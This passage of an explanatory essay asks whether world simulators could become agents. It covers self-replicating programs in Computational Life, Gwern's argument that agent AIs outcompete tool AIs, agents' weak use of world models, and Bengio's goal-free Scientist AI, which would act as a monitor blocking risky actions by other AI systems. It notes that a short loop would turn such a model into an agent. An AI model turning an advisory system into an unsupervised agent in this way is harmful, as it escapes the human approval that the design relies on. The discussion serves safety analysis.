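The simulated animals can reproduce, and they die if they run out of something essential. In one ecosystem, the numbers of wolves and deer rose and fell in linked cycles, as they can in nature. In another, small sea creatures began to move up and down each day. The designers did not program either pattern, but they did choose what made the animals happy, and the resulting behaviour resembles that of simple animals.

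In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used no reward at all. They filled a simulated world with random programs that could interact and rewrite themselves. None of the programs could copy itself at first, and no rule favoured copying. Self-replicating programs still tended to appear, with or without random mutations, and more complex dynamics followed.

Once a replicator exists, it needs no outside reward to spread. If it doubles every round, it can fill a population of 100,000 programs in about 17 rounds. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes an older system, Tierra, which started with a handwritten replicator and made programs compete for memory and processing time. In the newer work, the first replicators arose by themselves, but *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that a fixed interpreter,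 the program that carries out the instructions, still governs every interaction.

The appearance of replicators in *Computational Life* is the best experimental result for the complexity version. They appeared under an unchanging rule, so a climate model's unchanging rule does not by itself rule out new abilities. But the state in *Computational Life* consists of instructions that the interpreter carries out, so a change in the state can change what happens next in an open-ended way. A climate model's state consists of temperatures, winds and similar quantities, and no arrangement of them works as a program that copies itself. Even in *Computational Life*, the ability that emerged was copying, and on Earth it took billions of years to get from the first replicators to animals with brains.

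### Whether people will add agency

Even if a simulator does not become an agent by itself, people may have strong reasons to turn it into one. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that they do. A tool AI only gives information or advice, while an agent AI acts. Branwen gave two main reasons why agents would outcompete tools.

Waiting for people to approve each decision takes time and money. Surtrac can revise its plan for a junction every second, which would be impossible if an engineer had to approve every change. An agent can also improve its own knowledge by choosing what to observe, what to compute and which experiments to run. For example, an agent that controlled the congestion sign could run the experiment that a passive model cannot.

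The argument is strongest where decisions are frequent and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker for climate policy, where governments make few decisions and make them slowly, so little is lost by waiting for them to act on a model's advice. Boston also benefited from Google's advice on traffic signals while the city's engineers kept control.

Developers have already connected language models to forecasting programs. Gemini uses WeatherNext 3, and Traffic-R1 relies on separate traffic forecasts. In both cases, the forecasting program can remain a simulator while the language model handles requests or makes decisions.

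So far, language-model agents have struggled to use simulators to look ahead. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents on tasks such as navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. Some of its instructions required the agents to simulate their plans before answering.

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) found that simulation adds little for agents that operate computers if they already have a tutorial for the task. In one method it tested, the agent considers three possible actions and simulates each of them three times before acting. The same language model proposes the actions and predicts their results, so the simulation may give the agent little new knowledge. A specialised weather or traffic model would add more. Even so, these results suggest that developers still have to train agents to know when to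 simulate and how to use the results.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building powerful models without goals. In the proposed system, a world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference program uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would be designed to explain the world without trying to change it. Scientists could use it for research. It could also check actions proposed by other AI systems, estimating the probability that each will cause harm and blocking those that are too risky.

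Scientist AI is close to the simulator that believers in the prediction version imagine, but its designers want to keep it free of goals. Such a system seems possible in theory, but keeping it free of goals would be harder. Anyone with unrestricted access could write a short program that lists possible actions, uses the model to find the one most likely to achieve some aim, carries out that action and repeats. The program would be an agent, and every improvement to Scientist AI would make it more capable. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on controlling who can use the model and for what, as well as on how developers train it.
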